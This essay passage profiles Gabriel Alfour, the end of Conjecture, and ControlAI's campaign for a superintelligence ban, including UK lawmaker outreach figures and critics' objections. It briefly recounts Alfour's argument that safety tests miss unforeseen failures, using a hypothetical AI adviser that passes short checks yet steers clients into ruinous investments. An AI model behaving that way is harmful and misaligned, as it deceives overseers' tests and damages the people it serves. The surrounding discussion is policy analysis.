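In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was coming to an end. According to one summary of the retrospective, funding constraints and commercial competition had already forced the company to change direction in 2025. In April 2022, readers had raised the risk of commercial pressure on the research.

In June 2026, however, Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still described cognitive emulation as something the company was building and invited people to express interest in a job in London. Websites are often out of date, so Leahy's announcement is better evidence of the company's situation at the time.

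Leahy now works for ControlAI, whose page *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director, focused on policy. Black's current position is unclear, since neither that page nor Conjecture's home page mentions him. Alfour was still using a Conjecture email address in July 2025, when he was also advising ControlAI. There seems to have been no separate announcement that he had left Conjecture.

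## Campaigning, writing and present activities

Alfour seems to have done more at ControlAI than help found and advise it. He says he originated its main strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), and has mentioned raising money for the group. In June 2026, his biography on ControlAI's website didn't describe him as an advisor, but it listed subjects he could explain to general audiences, so he presumably also speaks for the group in public.

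The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Alfour thinks this is necessary because nobody knows how to make such a system safe, or how to tell whether it is.

### Why he distrusts safety tests

Alfour explained this view in his July 2025 interview with Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking. He said that aligning an AI system requires much more than making it obey. People have to find out what others value, using a method that can be trusted, and then reconcile values that conflict, such as those of atheists and Christians. The system also has to make plans that hold up when its predictions are wrong. Alfour thinks researchers are a long way from solving any of these problems. He calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it is not yet a science, because researchers have no agreed vocabulary, no objective measure of progress and no way to establish which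 of two methods is better.

AI companies test their models and train them to correct the failures they find. Greenberg suggested that a listener might expect this process to eventually fix every problem on a finite list. Alfour replied that tests only cover failures somebody has thought of. Once a model passes them all, he said, its developers have no way left to find out whether it is aligned. He compared the developers to a child writing tests for an AI. If the AI passed, nobody would conclude that it shared the values of adults.

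He also doubts that short tests reveal much about how an AI system will behave over long periods. For example, a bank might spend an hour checking that an AI adviser follows instructions and quotes correct prices. The adviser could pass and still tend to recommend investments that please clients this month and ruin them in ten years. Greenberg thought visible failures by AI agents might teach people to be more careful. Alfour was sceptical, because people stop using a system where it fails immediately but often can't trace a harm that builds up over months.

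Greenberg then objected that companies don't have to get everything right the first time, since they build a model, try it out and improve the next one. Alfour agreed that trial and error could work, but complained that the companies are cutting it short because they want to automate AI research and reach superintelligence as fast as possible. The less AI development depends on people, the harder it becomes for people to correct it. He would accept gradual progress under an international agreement, with nobody using agents for longer tasks until they had proved safe on shorter ones in many settings.

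That concession is in tension with his doubts about short tests, because permission for each longer task would still depend on results from shorter ones. It makes sense if every step is small enough for people to undo a mistake. The underlying disagreement is therefore about speed. If AI research accelerates as sharply as Alfour expects, companies may lose the ability to fix errors before they realize they have lost it. If it doesn't, ordinary trial and error looks much better. In the interview, he gave little evidence for such a sharp acceleration.

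On the forum LessWrong, Alfour has made a more specific argument against relying on evaluations. He thinks there is an "overhang", a gap between what people get out of existing models and what they could get with better techniques. His example is coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, which owe much of their ability to the software around the model. He argues that testers without the best techniques will underestimate a model and give false reassurance, but that developing those techniques in public helps everyone make models more capable. His targets include METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The dilemma is less severe if testers keep their methods private, but their results are then harder for outsiders to check.

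### The Direct Institutional Plan

Before the DIP, according to Alfour, ControlAI first ran short campaigns on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get funding started. It then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, but its first attempts used traditional methods, and it could not tell how much difference they made.

The plan that followed, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps and is open to anyone who wants to take part. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI proposes banning the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibiting dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and licensing advanced AI. Before running a system, companies would also have to show that it would not use a forbidden capability. The second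 step is to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

Alfour explained the second step in an essay published on 21 February 2026, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He argues that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so the main task is to tell them. He says other policy organisations behave as if the difficulty were persuading lawmakers. In his account, these organisations worry about the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable to discuss, and talk about less alarming subjects to stay respectable. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction.

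He describes the work as a pipeline with four stages:

1. **Attention.** ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through unsolicited emails.
2. **Information.** Staff brief politicians in person. The document Alfour shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which heads of AI companies and leading academics signed. For the public there are longer texts.
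3. **Persuasion.** ControlAI mostly skips this stage, because Alfour finds that people who learn of a threat to their lives already care about it.
4. **Action.** A single representative can do little alone, so staff have to work out a suitable step for each one.

*The Compendium*, one of the longer texts Alfour co-wrote, appeared about a year before the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It begins with the claim that "ideologically motivated companies" are racing to build AI smarter than humans, with support from Big Tech and growing government involvement. A reader of Alfour's essay questioned this opening, asking whether the companies mainly wanted money and were themselves Big Tech. The answer affects policy, because fines and legal liability can change the plans of a company that wants profit but may do little to deter one that believes it has a mission.

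The "spectre" of the essay's title is Alfour's name for a habit he sees in the AI safety community of producing respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction risk. Engineers can join the safety team of an AI company or evaluate models, policy experts can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and donors can fund all of them. Each choice is defensible, but he thinks that together they caused the public to hear about the danger ten years too late.

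Alfour had already made an economic version of this argument on the forum. A company that needs safety researchers for its reputation might have to offer them concessions, but it can offer less as more of them become willing to work there. He names 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, among those that have increased the supply of willing researchers. His argument weakens the case for joining a company to gain influence over it, but doesn't address the value of the research done there.

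### Results in Britain

ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024, including members of the House of Commons, the unelected House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

| Date | UK supporters | Contact with UK lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | More than 20 | More than one in three of those briefed gave support |
| February 2026 | 112 | More than 150 briefed |
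| 5 May 2026 | 125 | More than 160 meetings |

All these numbers come from ControlAI or its staff. The last row appears in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They put the success rate of meetings at 48.5%, counting only politicians who had not already given their support. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 supporters, so perhaps 45 or more of the 125 signed up in another way. They estimate that emails from the public explain five to ten of those.

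These are good results for roughly three full-time staff who started without parliamentary contacts. Alfour was right on one important point, since many politicians were willing to sign a statement about extinction. His claim that persuasion is the easiest stage has weaker support. About half of the lawmakers who hear the briefing don't sign, so information is not enough for many of them.

Readers reproduced the statement that supporters signed in the essay's comments. The supporters note that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and AI executives have called reducing extinction risk a global priority, and they warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but they don't call for a ban. A politician could sign the statement without accepting any of the stricter policies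 in the DIP.

### The argument with his readers

One critic counted 35 of the 650 members of the Commons among the 112 supporters and doubted that this was impressive. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on the harms of AI chatbots, which suggested that signatures for statements critical of AI were fairly easy to get. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random. Only one, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had talked about subjects such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres.

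Alfour answered that he had not written an impact report but was arguing that experts had wrongly declared the subject untouchable. He reminded the critic of two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic replied that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

Alfour's answer adequately defends the narrow claim about the experts. But the essay goes further and says that other approaches "don't work", without making the comparison with the DIP that this claim requires. It also asks readers who object to consider why objections were their first thought, which treats disagreement as a symptom of the spectre and leaves no way for a sceptic to be right.

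Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions from "real" ones, arguing that signing a vague statement is easy and may require only information, while passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires lawmakers to accept the whole argument behind it. Alfour said this was easy to claim in hindsight, when the statements existed and the laws did not. He described his goal as a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last.

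Alfour and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued more sharply over the deepfakes campaign, and neither persuaded the other. Habryka called the campaign misleading and suspected that ControlAI had used deepfakes as a pretext for slowing down AI. Alfour pointed to the campaign's warnings about fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and asked which parts exaggerated the problem. He also said that Habryka had never sent him the case against the campaign.

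Alfour values honesty apart from its results. He considers it dishonest for people at policy organisations to believe in extinction risk without making that abundantly clear, and he criticised the UK's AI Security Institute for omitting the subject from a report on trends. Readers can agree with him about honesty whether or not the DIP is the most effective campaign.

A reader who liked the plan made the best objection, arguing that politicians take warnings more seriously when researchers can show them how AI systems fail. A good physicist should therefore probably study the inside of models and leave the briefings to good speakers, the reader said. Lake's speech supports this argument because, according to the first critic, it relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Alfour dismisses that kind of work as a distraction in his essay.

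### How the campaign compares with others

Unlike Alfour's essay, the Torchbearer assessment attempts to compare ControlAI with other campaigns. It covers eight British ones, including Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill, but no other AI safety work. It places ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment.

Its figures support a more modest conclusion. Zero Hour gained 246 members of the Commons and Lords in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or 94 a year, but 32 of them sit in the devolved legislatures. Without those, the rate is about 70 a year. ControlAI is also the younger campaign, and the politicians easiest to convince tend to sign first. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had around 46 after 16 months. The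 People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a public that already agreed with it, advantages ControlAI lacked.

The assessment also shows a weakness in how ControlAI has carried out the DIP, which is supposed to reach the executive as well as Parliament. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. The campaign has succeeded mostly with members of Parliament who hold no government office.

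### From a statement to a bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has come closest to taking the series of increasingly difficult actions that Alfour described. He supported ControlAI's campaign, and in March 2026 he proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's input, to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

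On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The same day, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on efforts to pass such bans in Britain and the United States. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. ControlAI published the letter, and Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

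This partly answers the complaint about vague statements, because these politicians explicitly supported a ban. But the government said it did not support the bill. Sobel had used a procedure that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The Commons was due to take up the bill again on 13 November.

Lake, the one MP in the critic's sample who had spoken about superintelligence, also became more active. In October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake would call for limits on developing superintelligence and for an international agreement. In November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described the debate Lake was preparing to lead as the first in the Commons on the subject. ControlAI had met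 Lake by February, but its influence is easier to establish in Sobel's case, because it helped draft the amendment.

### Other countries and the middle powers

A ban in Britain alone would not stop companies elsewhere, so the DIP depends on other countries too. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the combined number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to over 100 in two months. The group says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings in Canada, where Miotti and Leahy testified. According to ControlAI's page on its American work, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

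Alfour's forum profile includes two 2025 pieces on the international side of the problem, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* and *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. He appears to have helped write both, since he puts other people's names on posts that share their work. Middle powers are influential countries that are not superpowers.

ControlAI gives them a similar role in its strategy. It wants a coalition of countries that treat superintelligence as a threat to their security, as they do nuclear weapons. The members would ban it at home and use inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring to stop others from building it. This would require great economic and diplomatic power, particularly if the United States or China did not join.

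Alfour himself has doubts about the political will for a ban. In a discussion of his post on "points of no return", he wrote that a single G20 country could once have made a ban its own priority, or a Western country could have led a common fight against Big Tech. He now finds that kind of leadership almost inconceivable. He also fears that governments could become so dependent on AI interests that they lose the ability to regulate them. That is a problem for the DIP because, although a coalition reduces the burden on each member, individual countries still need to act first and build support for a treaty.

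### Alfour in late 2026

Alfour's part in the British campaign of late 2026 is unclear. By his account the plan was his idea, but politicians introduced the bill and led the debates, and ControlAI's staff handled the briefings. There is no clear sign that he had started another organisation by then. He has a blog, Cognition Café, and in his February essay he said he would probably write more about where the spectre came from. He also said he might write a longer piece on the DIP, addressing whether the approach works outside Britain and whether signatures lead to regulation, both of which he considered fair questions.
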